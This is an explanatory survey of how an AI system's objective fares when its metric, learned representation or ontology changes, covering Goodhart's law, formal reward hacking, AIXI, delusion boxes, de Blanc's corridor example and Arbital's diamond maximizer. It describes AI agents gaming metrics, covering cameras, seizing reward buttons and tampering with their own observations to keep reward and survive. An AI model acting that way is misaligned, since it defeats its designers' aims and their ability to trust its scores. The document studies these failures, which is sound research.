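# What stays fixed when an AI system revises the terms of its own objective

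## How an objective is stated, and which parts of it can change

In artificial intelligence, an objective is what the makers of a system want it to bring about, such as a clean house, a won game, or working software. A machine cannot pursue an objective until someone expresses it in terms the machine can compute with. Those terms may be a score, a set of internal signals, or a description of the world that ranks some states above others. All of them can change while the system runs. An agent may learn that the kinds of things its goal refers to do not exist, or a research program that can edit its own files may replace the code that grades it. Whether the original aim survives depends largely on what stays the same while the terms change. Theorists took up the problem around 2011, when it concerned hypothetical robots, and by 2026 it also applied to AI agents that run machine-learning experiments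 on their own.

### The parts of a cleaning robot's goal

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses a fictional office-cleaning robot to illustrate many of the ways a goal can go wrong. Suppose the robot works in a family home instead, and its objective is a clean house. It has no sensor for "a clean house", so its engineers give it a metric, which is a computable score that stands in for the objective. Here the metric is the grams of dirt the robot picks up. The evaluator is whatever produces the score, in this case a small scale under the dust bin.

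To find dirt, the robot uses a neural network that turns each camera image into a few hundred numbers, called features, which vary with the edges, textures and dark specks in the image. These features are the robot's representation of what it sees. The robot also keeps a model of the house, which contains rooms that can be clean or dirty, dirt that can be on the floor or in the bin, and people who can be in the way. These kinds of things, and the states they can be in, make up the robot's ontology.

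Current AI systems have the same layers, though engineers rarely write them out so neatly. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists some everyday metrics: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and unit tests (small automatic checks) for working code. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three usual evaluators for large language models: a network that learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer, an AI model acting as judge, and a program that checks the answer. Each reduces many considerations to one number, and problems arise when that number ranks two outcomes differently than the objective would.

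### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes unreliable once somebody optimizes it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's original version, that a pattern found in past data is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Suppose a robot is meant to clean a floor that holds 100 grams of dirt, and is scored by how many grams it collects. As long as the robot only sweeps, every gram it collects is a gram off the floor, so the metric tracks the objective perfectly. But a learning algorithm that searches a wider range of routines could find one that sweeps up all the dirt, tips it back out on the carpet, and does this three times. That routine scores 300, three times the score for sweeping the floor clean once, and leaves all 100 grams on the floor.

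Reward hacking means raising the metric in a way that does not serve the objective. (The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward.) *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a metric and an objective "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies, or ways of behaving, in opposite orders. Its example is also a cleaning robot. A house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and cleaning each is worth 1 to the owner. A metric that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the first at 1 and the second at 2. A metric that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, even though it omits the kitchen, because no choice of rooms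 scores higher on it than another while being worth less to the owner.

The metric is no longer safe if the robot can act at random some of the time. One possible plan is to always clean the kitchen and to clean the attic on half of all days. This plan is worth 1.5 to the owner on average and scores 0.5 on the two-room metric. A second plan is to clean only the attic, which is worth 1 and scores 1. The metric ranks the second plan higher, although it is worth less to the owner. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all randomized policies, no metric is safe in their sense unless either the metric or the true reward is constant, meaning that it gives every policy the same value.

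This result is strong, but it depends on a strict definition and shows only that a bad pair of policies exists. It leaves open whether any training process would move from the better policy to the worse one. How much harm optimization does depends on the errors in the metric. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the metric as the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, very large errors are very rare and the effect is weak. If large errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's own), the metric and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores, so raising the score further makes things worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) uses the same setup to describe the extremes, in which the goal either rises to its maximum along with the metric or falls to its minimum.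 Ordinary testing can miss the damage because it samples ordinary scores, while the damage occurs at extreme ones.

### A change at each level

So far the metric has stayed put and only the robot's behavior has changed. The terms of the goal can change too.

The metric can change while the objective, a clean house, stays the same. An engineer notices that the robot ignores sticky patches, which add almost nothing to a score based on the weight of dirt collected, and edits the score to count square meters of floor that pass a visual check. The new score has different loopholes. The robot no longer gains by emptying its bin on the carpet, but it might gain by putting a rug over a stain.

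For the representation, suppose the engineers had written the goal in terms of the network's features. In their tests, feature 212 rose whenever crumbs were in view, so they told the robot to keep feature 212 low. Later they fit a better camera and retrain the network on its images. The network becomes better at recognizing objects, but nothing in the training ties feature 212 to crumbs, and afterwards it responds mainly to shadows under furniture. The line of code that states the goal is the same, but the robot now moves lamps to reduce shadows. Amodei and colleagues noticed a milder form of this dependence when they considered penalizing a robot for changing its surroundings. Whether a spinning fan counts as an unchanging part of the room or a constantly changing one depends on how the robot represents the room. They also expected sophisticated reward functions to need abstract concepts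 that neural networks would have to learn, which makes more of the goal depend on the learned representation. Engineers can train the reward part in advance and then freeze it, but Amodei and colleagues point out that it then cannot learn anything further, which may create other weaknesses.

The ontology can change even if every sensor and every feature works properly. The robot began with a model in which "dirt" was one kind of thing, present in each room in some amount. After some months, the model that best predicts what happens in the house has replaced this one kind with several: crumbs on the carpet, soil in the flowerpots, flour on the worktop while somebody is baking, and sand in a child's play tray. People are pleased when the robot removes the crumbs and annoyed when it removes the soil, but the instruction to reduce dirt doesn't specify which of the new kinds it covers. The robot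 has replaced the ontology in which its goal made sense, a problem that de Blanc (2011) named an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

These changes come about in different ways. A person can deliberately edit a metric, as can the robot if it has write access, and a log can record who made the edit and when. (A metric may also shift by accident, as when the scale under the bin wears out, but anyone can catch that by weighing a known kilogram.) The other two changes can happen without any decision about the goal. The engineers retrained the network to see better, and the robot revised its model because the old one predicted badly. Both changes are improvements by the standard used to make them, and they affect the goal only as a side effect. Write-protecting the file would prevent edits to the metric but not the other two changes.

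### Goals about inputs and goals about the world

In the theory, a goal is a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible state or history, with higher numbers for those the agent is to prefer. For each available action, the agent multiplies the utility of every outcome by its probability given that action, then adds up the results. It takes the action with the largest total. The most important distinction for this report is whether the utility function applies to the agent's own inputs, such as sensor readings, or to states of the outside world.

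AIXI is the best-known agent of the first sort. Marcus Hutter devised it as a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent, and describes it informally in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012). In each cycle, AIXI acts, and the environment returns an observation (a camera image, say) and a numerical reward. AIXI does not know what environment it is in, so it considers every computer program that could have produced its inputs so far. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much. AIXI discards a program as soon as it contradicts what AIXI has observed. It then chooses the action that leads to the largest expected sum of rewards over the rest of its life, averaged over the remaining programs with these weights. Nobody can build AIXI because it is not computable, but it is useful as an upper limit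 against which to compare computable agents, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes.

An agent like AIXI cannot have an ontological crisis. Its goal is to make the numbers on its reward channel large, and every program it uses to model the world predicts those numbers. Any ontology it has is, in Hutter's words, "implicit in these programs", so it can switch from a program that describes rooms and dirt to one that describes particles without changing its goal.

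The drawback is that AIXI maximizes the signal from its reward channel, which is not what its makers care about. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes someone who wants an apricot on a plate and rewards an AI by pressing a button on seeing one. The AI could earn the same reward with a convincing fake apricot or by taking control of the button. Similarly, if the cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can cover its camera.

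Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked out when an agent would tamper with its own observations. They gave a family of AIXI-like agents a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward for working without the box in a world that has one. Using the box is worth at least P, since it delivers a reward of 1 whenever it exists. Working without it is worth at most P·r + (1 − P), which generously assumes a reward of 1 if there is no box. Using the box is therefore worth more once P is greater than 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the agent switches to the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists, and if r is 0.9, by the time it is about 91 percent sure. A higher reward for working without the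 box delays the switch, but if the agent explores enough, its estimate will pass any threshold short of certainty.

Hutter thought AIXI would probably not drug itself in this way, because it would die and collect little reward. Ring and Orseau's treatment of agents that can die suggests a different outcome. Under simplifying conditions, the best reward-maximizing agent leaves the box on permanently and behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. It protects itself because dying would end its reward, but it has no reason to resume cleaning.

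Not every goal about inputs has this defect. Ring and Orseau found one agent that would not keep using the box. Its utility comes from observations it could not predict, and it learns nothing from data it has made up. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from sums of rewards to a wide class of utility functions over the whole history of actions and inputs, partly because AI alignment may call for a utility function that the user can specify. In principle, such a function can capture the goal of a clean house. Amodei and colleagues observe that some reward over actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, but that it is often far too complicated to use. Someone would have to work out which of all possible camera recordings mean that the house is clean, given everything the robot did to its camera.

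The alternative is to state the goal directly in terms of the world, which is also how people's own goals seem to work. *The Pointers Problem* argues that human values are about latent variables, which are unobserved quantities in a person's model of the world that explain what the person observes. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of a woman in Dominica who donates to the Against Malaria Foundation. She wants to change something far away that she may never see.

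In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed building agents that first infer a model of their environment from their actions and observations, then compute utility from the state of that model. A cleaning robot built this way gains nothing by covering its camera, because its model still contains the dirty floor, along with the cloth over the lens. Hibbard supported the proposal with two worked examples and acknowledged that they were not a proof for agents in general, but the reasoning is persuasive within that limit.

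A goal about the world works only if it refers to something in the agent's model. Hibbard's agent learns its model after its designers have written the utility function, so they have to write specifications, such as descriptions or pictures of dirt, and hope that these will match some structure in the model. Designers who know the environment completely, as with chess, don't have this difficulty, and designers who know nothing about it cannot write such a function at all. The physical world is only partly known, and Hibbard concedes that the specifications may match nothing in the agent's model of it, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking. A match can also be lost later, if the robot revises its model and the new one does not include dirt. A goal about the world therefore resists tampering with the agent's inputs but can fail when the agent's ontology changes, and the reverse is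 true of a goal about inputs.

### Four questions

To find out what became of an objective when a system changed the terms of it, one needs to know four things.

1. Where did the designers state the objective: in a metric, a representation or an ontology?
2. What changed?
3. What stayed fixed?
4. Who, or what, kept it fixed?

The robot's designers stated its objective in terms of its ontology, its list of the kinds of things that exist, and that list later stopped including dirt. The robot's camera and wheels stayed the same, but they don't help in deciding whether the flour counts as dirt. A box of photographs that the family had labelled "clean" and "dirty" would help. The photographs would serve as an anchor, something that stays fixed so that people or programs can check a revised goal against it, but only as long as whoever looks after the box keeps the robot from relabelling them.

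## A robot whose corridor is longer than its map

In de Blanc's first example of an ontological crisis, an agent has learned classical mechanics, and its goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the programmers can state the goal as a condition on atoms. Then the agent switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, so the condition has nothing to apply to. The agent cannot plan until a person or procedure restates the goal in the new terms. De Blanc proposed such a procedure and tried it on a much smaller case, a robot whose map shows four squares in a corridor that has five.

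### Models with a finite number of states

The procedure applies to what de Blanc calls finite state models. In these models, the world is always in one of a finite number of hidden states, and the agent cannot see which. At each time step, the agent outputs a motor symbol (its action), the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol (its observation). The new state depends only on the previous state and the action, and the observation depends only on the new state. Both can be partly random.

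Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, whose columns represent the current state and whose rows represent the next state. Each column lists the probabilities of the possible next states, so its entries add up to 1. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. A model with n states, m actions and s possible observations therefore consists of m matrices of size n × n and one of size s × n.

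The robot can step left or right along the corridor, and a step into an end wall leaves it in place. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its old model, O₀, has one state for each of four squares. The matrix for a step right has a 1 in the second row of its first column, because a step right from square 1 leads to square 2. The second and third columns of A₀ are identical, because squares 2 and 3 look the same. The new model, O₁, follows the same pattern but has five squares, and the middle three look alike. The goal is to stand at the right end, so the utility function U assigns 1 to square 4 of the old model and 0 to the other squares.

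*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) sets out the standard mathematics for an agent of this kind. In the basic version, the agent's model stays fixed, and each observation changes only its belief about which state it is in. That is enough for a robot to work out where it is on a map. But if the robot replaces the map, U no longer gives a value to any state the robot believes in.

### Mapping new states onto old ones

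De Blanc leaves U as it is and builds a map φ from the new states to the old ones, whereas other researchers have looked for an ontology that never needs replacing. The map is stochastic, meaning it assigns each new state probabilities over the old states. A new state is then worth the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities. For a robot that wants to be on square 4, a new state that maps to old square 4 with probability 0.3 and to old square 3 with probability 0.7 is worth 0.3.

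He sets three requirements for φ:

1. Only the structure of the two models may determine φ. The names of the states are irrelevant.
2. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that they are identical apart from the names of their states, φ should match each state to its counterpart.
3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be such a matching.

The second seems unnecessary, since an agent has no reason to replace a model with a copy of it, and he includes it mainly as a special case of the third. He defends the third by arguing that two models of the same reality should both resemble that reality, and so resemble each other. This argument works for corridors but is less convincing for atoms and quantum states, where two models can both predict a thermometer's readings well and have little internal structure in common.

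The first requirement also rules out some useful information. Suppose the robot learns that its wheels slipped between squares 2 and 3 while it was drawing the old map, so that it missed the square there. It would then know exactly how the old squares correspond to the new ones. But φ cannot use this information, because the structure of the two models does not include how the old map came to be wrong.

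### Scoring a map by its predictions

To turn "nearly isomorphic" into a number, de Blanc combines two existing ideas. One is bisimulation, which Milner and Park introduced around 1980 in the theory of concurrent computer processes. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that two states are bisimilar if they lead to indistinguishable behavior. Exact bisimulation is all or nothing. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) calls it too stringent and replaces it with a measure of "how bisimilar" two states are. De Blanc wants something similar for whole models, with each simulating the other as accurately as possible.

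For this he needs a second map, from old states to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. Suppose the robot wants to predict the result of a step left from new square 4 but can calculate only with the old model. It converts new square 4 into old squares with φ, applies the old matrix for a step left, and converts the result back with φ⁻¹. The new model predicts new square 3 directly, and the two predictions should agree. The same should hold for every state and action, and also when the new model is used to predict moves between old states. Observations have to match as well. A₀φ, which gives the old model's predicted observations for each new state, should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀.

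The other idea is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. An observer's surprise at an outcome is minus the logarithm of the probability the observer gave it. Surprise is zero for an outcome the observer was sure of, and infinite for one the observer thought impossible. If the true probabilities are r and the observer believes s, the divergence is

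D(r‖s) = Σ r(z) log [r(z)/s(z)],

summed over all outcomes z. Levine describes this as the mean excess surprise of an observer who believes s when r is true. It is zero only if r and s are the same, and exchanging them usually changes its value.

De Blanc treats the columns of the original matrices as the truth and the translated columns as approximations, and adds up the divergences. He chooses φ and φ⁻¹ together to make this total as small as possible:

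Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(His displayed formula has an extra factor in each of the two observation terms, which in the corridor would mean multiplying a 5 × 4 matrix by a 3 × 5 one. His prose describes the terms as they stand above.)

Nothing in the corridor is random, so the true prediction always gives one outcome probability 1, and each column's divergence is the negative log of the probability that the maps give that outcome. In the maps he eventually found, φ sends new square 4 to old square 3 with certainty. A step left from there leads to old square 2, which φ⁻¹ spreads over new square 2 (probability 0.715), new square 3 (0.270) and new square 1 (0.014). The correct result of a step left from new square 4 is new square 3, so this move adds −ln 0.270, or about 1.3, to the total.

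### Four squares become five

De Blanc searched for the maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that improve the score. The search stops when no small change helps, but it may have reached only a local optimum, with better solutions elsewhere. He ran it ten times, found several local optima and published the best. The table gives his φ, and the last two columns show its effect on two goals.

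| New square | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For the goal of standing at the right end, new square 5 is worth 1 and every other square is worth 0. He had thought this the most plausible answer beforehand. He would also have accepted, less readily, standing one step short of the right end, because the corridor is longer than expected.

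The answer is right, but the test was easy. The robot sees the right-end signal only at the right end, and both models include that signal. A φ that sent new square 5 to a middle square would give zero probability to an observation that is certain in square 5, and the penalty for that is infinite. The observation terms therefore determine how this goal is translated, even without the transition matrices. A robot whose goal was about its inputs, to see the right-end signal, would have behaved the same way without any translation.

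De Blanc also observes that translating from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true of the old squares, since squares 2 and 3 each return to themselves with a probability of about 0.85, but it overstates the recovery for the new ones. New square 3 returns to itself with probability 0.276, less than its probability of ending up on square 2 (0.360) or square 4 (0.355). Translating five states into four and back necessarily loses some information, and here most of the loss is at the middle square.

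### A goal that the sensors cannot settle

A goal that no single observation identifies is a harder test. Suppose the programmers had wanted the robot on old square 3, which looks exactly like old square 2. De Blanc did not try this, but the values in the last column of the table follow from his matrix. New square 4 is worth 1, new square 3 is worth 0.496, and the rest are worth nothing. The robot would go to new square 4, or to new square 3 if something blocked the way.

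Whether this is a reasonable reading depends on why the programmers chose old square 3. It was one step from the right end and two steps from the left, and they didn't have to say which distance mattered because both picked out the same square. In a corridor of five squares, they pick out different ones. The robot should go to new square 4 if it is meant to stand just clear of a door at the right end. But if it is meant to stand under a lamp two steps from the left end, it should go to new square 3, and φ sends it to the wrong place. If the reason is unknown, new square 4 seems a sensible default because it is closer to the old relative position. Old square 3 was two-thirds of the way along the corridor, while new square 4 is three-quarters of the way along and new square 3 is halfway.

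The value of 0.496 is harder to defend. It comes from treating new square 3 as about equally likely to be old square 2 or old square 3. But the robot may know exactly where it is standing and still not know whether the goal covers that place, and exploring the corridor further will not resolve this. Averaging is fine if the programmers would call the middle square half as good. If they would say that it either counts or doesn't, a value near one-half is a reason to ask them, but the procedure has no step for doing so.

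### What stays fixed, and how far the method reaches

The motor and sensor alphabets, the lists of symbols the agent can send and receive, stay the same throughout. De Blanc assumes that they are fixed properties of the agent's body and considers only models that share them. The comparison between models depends on this assumption. "Step right" is the same action in both models, and the right-end signal is the same observation, so these symbols guide the translation at the two ends of the corridor but help much less in the middle.

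The original utility function also stays fixed, along with the ontology in which the programmers wrote it. In practice, he suggests, an agent might have a probability distribution over many ontologies. The programmers would write a utility function for one they understood, and the procedure would translate it into all the others before anyone switched the agent on. They could inspect the translations in advance, at least for small models, but the plan covers only ontologies within the family they specified.

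He calls the method ad hoc and says he wants to open the subject rather than close it. He leaves continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and changes of sensors or motors to others. He concedes that the method is not computationally tractable for large ontologies. The corridor needs only 40 numbers, 20 for each map. A model of a house with 30 objects, each either in its place or out of it, has 2³⁰ states, or about a billion, and a map between two models of that size has about 10¹⁸ entries. Local optima are a more serious problem here than in most uses of hill climbing, because the output is the agent's goal. Two identical robots could end up with different goals if their searches started from different random numbers.

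There is also no guarantee that the agent will do well by its original goal after the translation. Tao, Xu and You (2025) prove a guarantee for a related problem in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*. They define a distance between a state in one model and a state in another, based on how much the rewards for the same action differ and how far apart the resulting states are. Suppose an agent maps each new state to an old one and follows a policy that is optimal in the old model. Its loss, compared with the best policy for the new model, is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest distance between a new state and its old counterpart, where γ is a number below 1 that sets how much the agent discounts later rewards. But the distance requires rewards in both models. De Blanc's robot has none for the five-square corridor until it has translated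 its goal, and using the translated values as rewards would only check the translation against itself. Later work on concepts that carry over between models looks for conditions under which a translation is guaranteed.

### Two objections from LessWrong

In 2011 a reader posted Peter de Blanc's paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* for discussion on the forum LessWrong, where two commenters criticized it. One agreed that the problem was important but thought it involved too many hard philosophical questions for anyone to look for specific algorithms yet. The commenter called that approach "doomed or at least highly premature" and wondered whether de Blanc meant it only as a teaching device.

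The corridor example partly supports this. Finding the right end requires no philosophy. For old square 3, the procedure returns definite numbers but doesn't settle what the programmers meant, because their reasons (the door or the lamp) appear in neither model. People often rely on such reasons when their own picture of the world changes. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* describes a believer who loses faith in God. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, adds that such a person may keep helping the poor but come to justify it by the common good instead of scripture. De Blanc recommended studying how people reinterpret their values.

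Pärnpuu also argues that the problem is several problems that need different tools. Some arise when a model becomes more or less detailed, and others when the context changes but the level of detail does not. For example, pointing a finger is neutral in one culture and insulting in another. A robot that moved between the two could keep the same model of how fingers move, so φ would match pointing to pointing and carry over its old value. The commenter's doubts about the harder cases are therefore well founded. They are a weaker objection to a paper that set out to start a discussion, and a worked algorithm at least shows exactly which information is missing.

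The other commenter liked the general idea but asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and whether its lack of symmetry would make an agent behave erratically as it changed ontologies. The asymmetry matters little because his total includes both directions, so swapping the old and new models only swaps the roles of φ and φ⁻¹. If a robot translated its goal to five squares and then back to four, the goal would be slightly blurred, with old square 3 worth 0.856 and old square 2 worth 0.134. The robot would still prefer square 3, and it could avoid the blur by reusing its original utility function.

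The choice of measure matters more. A common symmetric alternative is total variation, the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a blunter φ sends new square 3 entirely to old square 2 and otherwise agrees with the published one. Its paired φ⁻¹ sends old squares 2 and 3 to new squares 2 and 4 and matches the ends. Of the 18 moves to predict (two actions from each of nine squares), these maps get 14 exactly right and four completely wrong. Their Kullback–Leibler total is infinite, because they give zero probability to outcomes that occur. Under total variation they score 4, which is better than the published maps' score of about 4.6. The mirror image, which sends new square 3 entirely to old square 3, also scores 4. All three versions of φ agree for the right-end goal. For the goal of standing on old square 3, new square 3 is worth 0.496 under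 the published φ, 0 under the blunt one and 1 under its mirror image, and neither model of the corridor gives a reason to prefer one of these values.

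## Making diamonds when physics turns out to be different

De Blanc's robot had two small maps and a search that could get stuck. A faster computer would have fixed the search, but it would not have revealed what the robot's programmers wanted from old square 3. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* assumes unlimited computing power to isolate the part of the problem that remains. It considers a diamond maximizer, an imaginary agent that turns as much of the universe as it can into diamond, designed by people who may be wrong about what diamond is ultimately made of.

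### A goal with a simple definition

The amount of diamond in the universe is the number of carbon atoms that have covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. (In a covalent bond, two atoms share electrons.) Human welfare is hard to define in any ontology, so if an agent told to promote it went wrong, nobody could tell whether the definition or the change of ontology caused the failure. Diamond avoids that confusion. If designers can't keep an agent aimed at diamond while its physics changes, they probably can't do it for anything more complicated.

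Two difficulties remain even if the agent has unlimited computing power, runs on a processor that nothing in the universe can damage or alter, doesn't reason about its own program, and meets no other agents like itself.

Arbital describes two problems with giving an agent the goal of making diamonds. The first is "unknown substrate". A carbon atom has six protons in its nucleus, and protons are made of quarks, but nobody knows whether quarks are made of something else. The second is "unknown representation". Even designers who had the final theory of physics might not know where to find diamonds in the agent's model of the world. AIXI, the ideal agent that treats every program predicting its inputs as a hypothesis, has this problem in an extreme form. The program that best predicts AIXI's webcam might simulate a distant civilization whose scientists predict webcam inputs. To count diamonds,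 the utility function would have to find those scientists inside the program and decode their thoughts. Even then, the count would be right only if the scientists had worked out how much diamond there was around AIXI.

Arbital predicts that the representation problem will arise first in practice. A realistic agent would think in terms of wings when designing an aircraft and atoms when doing chemistry, and it would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered any new physics.

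### An agent that can only imagine atoms

Designers could try to avoid the representation problem by specifying the representation themselves. Arbital's example is AIXI-atomic, which considers only universes made of classical atoms, roughly as physicists understood them in 1900. Each atom is a token with a type number, 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the type-6 tokens whose lists contain exactly four type-6 tokens. The designers also supply a rule that converts each imagined universe into the webcam images it would produce. The agent updates its beliefs on what the webcam shows and takes the action with the most expected diamond.

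Then the webcam shows AIXI-atomic the results of nuclear physics experiments. It can't switch to a nuclear model, because it has no such hypothesis. The simplest explanation it can form is that its universe contains an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam.

This agent never has an ontological crisis. If an agent's beliefs and its goal share one fixed ontology, and that ontology is rich enough, the agent can always explain a surprise by building a more complicated model out of the old parts. The utility function still works, but it now applies to the universe that supposedly contains the giant computer. To AIXI-atomic, a diamond in a jeweler's window is only a simulated diamond, a pattern in the computer's memory, and is worth nothing. The agent will try to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation. Arbital doesn't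 predict how it would behave, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

Arbital also explains the failure in terms of expected utility. Suppose an agent assigns a total probability p to universes made of quarks but gives them all the same utility, c. If no action affects p, these universes add p·c to the expected utility of every action, so they never affect which action is best. Even if p is 0.999999, the agent's choice depends entirely on the remaining one-in-a-million chance. An agent that gives quark universes zero probability makes the same choices. AIXI-atomic in effect cares only about carbon that is a basic ingredient of the universe.

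The designers stated this agent's objective in terms of a particular ontology and kept the utility function, the range of hypotheses and the rule for the webcam fixed. A comparison of the program before and after the experiments would show no change to the goal, yet the original aim was lost. Writing the goal in terms of today's physics would protect against this particular mistake, but physicists have had quantum field theory for less than a century, which is too short a time to assume that the theory is final.

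### Carbon-14 and simulated diamonds

Now suppose the agent can replace its ontology and moves from atoms to nuclei and electrons. The sensible thing would be to redefine a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and its electrons. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and says that nobody has proposed a formula for it, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. (De Blanc's method does carry a goal from one ontology to another, but only between models with finitely many states and the same sensors and motors.)

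A formula would still have to deal with isotopes. Every carbon nucleus has six protons, but carbon-12 has six neutrons and carbon-14 has eight. The two form the same chemical bonds, but carbon-14 is heavier and radioactive, and half of any sample turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. In the old ontology, all carbon atoms formed the same bonds, had the same weight and lasted forever, so the designers had no reason to say which of these properties mattered to them.

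The agent's plans depend on the answer. There are 7 moles of atoms (a mole is about 6 × 10²³) in 84 grams of carbon-12, but only 6 in 84 grams of carbon-14. An agent that counts atoms would prefer to make diamond from carbon-12, because it would get a sixth more for the same mass, while an agent that goes by weight would have no preference. Under the old physics, counting atoms and weighing them always gave the same ranking, so a designer could have written either measure into the objective.

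Arbital compares carbon-14 to chimpanzees. People who care about persons learn that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have only some of them. Chimpanzees have a smaller frontal cortex and some empathy and planning, but no recursive language. Agreeing on these facts doesn't settle how much to care about chimpanzees. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions takes a position on that, perhaps without noticing. Arbital suggests separating the formal part of the problem from the disputed part. A procedure might at least attach the goal to carbon-12 and then identify the doubtful cases, so that the agent can ask its programmers about them. Arbital prefers this to averaging over the candidates, as de Blanc's procedure did when it valued the middle square at 0.496.

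To ask its programmers, the agent also has to identify them. If it thinks of them as things made of carbon atoms, and its new physics has only quantum fields, it has the same problem with programmers that it had with diamonds. A commenter on the page doubted this, arguing that whatever process taught the agent what a programmer is could teach it again under the new theory, and that more likely the agent's idea of a programmer would adjust along with its physics. A broader objection in the same discussion is that the problem is an artifact of the example. Because diamond is so easy to define, designers are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to the diamond in it, a strategy that everybody expects to fail for real goals. This is a fair criticism of hard-coded definitions, but it has less force against the isotope question. A goal learned from labelled cases also has to treat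 carbon-14 somehow, and people who had never heard of isotopes would not have labelled cases by isotope.

A computer simulation of a diamond is a harder case than an isotope. It contains no carbon nuclei, so the six-proton definition excludes it. But one of Arbital's proposals for finding diamonds in an unfamiliar model is to search for a pattern of relations in which things made of six smaller things are each bound to four similar things in a tetrahedron, and a detailed simulation has that pattern too. Whether the search would count the simulation as a diamond depends on how the agent's model represents computers, which the designers of a diamond maximizer probably never considered.

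### Finding what played the old role

People have been through changes of ontology like this one and kept most of what they cared about. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* draws a rule from that experience. If X turns out to be composed of Y, one should by default feel about Y as one felt about X. Its main example is a species that values warmth for its own sake, as a fact about the outside world and not just a pleasant sensation. Scientists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some members despair because they think there is "really no such thing as heat". Others conclude that heat still exists and that they now know what it consists of.

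Physicists found that heat is not a basic ingredient of the universe, but Arbital argues that the despair also depends on a separate judgment that only basic ingredients can be valuable. That judgment is odd, since nobody had reason to expect the lowest level of physics to match the ideas people were born with. The case for keeping the value is especially easy to accept here because one can see how the particles do what heat did. Fast particles pass some of their motion to slower neighbors, which is heat flowing into a colder object, and water molecules that shake hard enough break out of the ice.

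The rule also needs a way to handle mistakes. Suppose the species had once believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and had decided that caloric made warmth good. If they then learned that caloric didn't exist, Arbital recommends going back to the feelings about warmth that came before the caloric theory and attaching those to the new physics, rather than looking for the nearest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity.

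Even the example of heat involves a choice, however. Physics teachers often define temperature as the average kinetic energy of the particles. This works for an ideal gas, where the energy per particle is (3/2)k_BT (k_B is a constant and T the temperature), but *Entropy and Temperature* calls it wrong as a definition. The general definition is 1/T = ∂S/∂U, the rate at which a body's entropy S rises as its energy U increases. Two bodies in contact stop exchanging energy on balance when this rate is the same for both, because no further transfer can then raise their total entropy. But entropy is a function of probabilities, and on this account probabilities describe what an observer knows, so temperature depends partly on the observer. Average kinetic energy does not. Both quantities have a claim to be what "temperature" always meant, and the choice between them, though a technical point for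 a physicist, would matter a great deal to someone who valued warmth as a fact about the outside world.

Arbital gives a simpler example of the general problem. If people had valued the "heat" of fires and of chili peppers as one thing, they would have to decide what to do when they learned that the two have nothing physical in common.

More damagingly, Arbital also concedes that a wish for consistency gives a confused agent no reason to choose one consistent set of values over another. It describes three agents: one that is confused about warmth, one that has erased all its feelings about warmth, and one that values the motion of particles. The last two are both consistent, and neither wants to become the other. Arbital then appeals to the intuition that someone who hasn't yet settled on any rules probably won't find it sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere.

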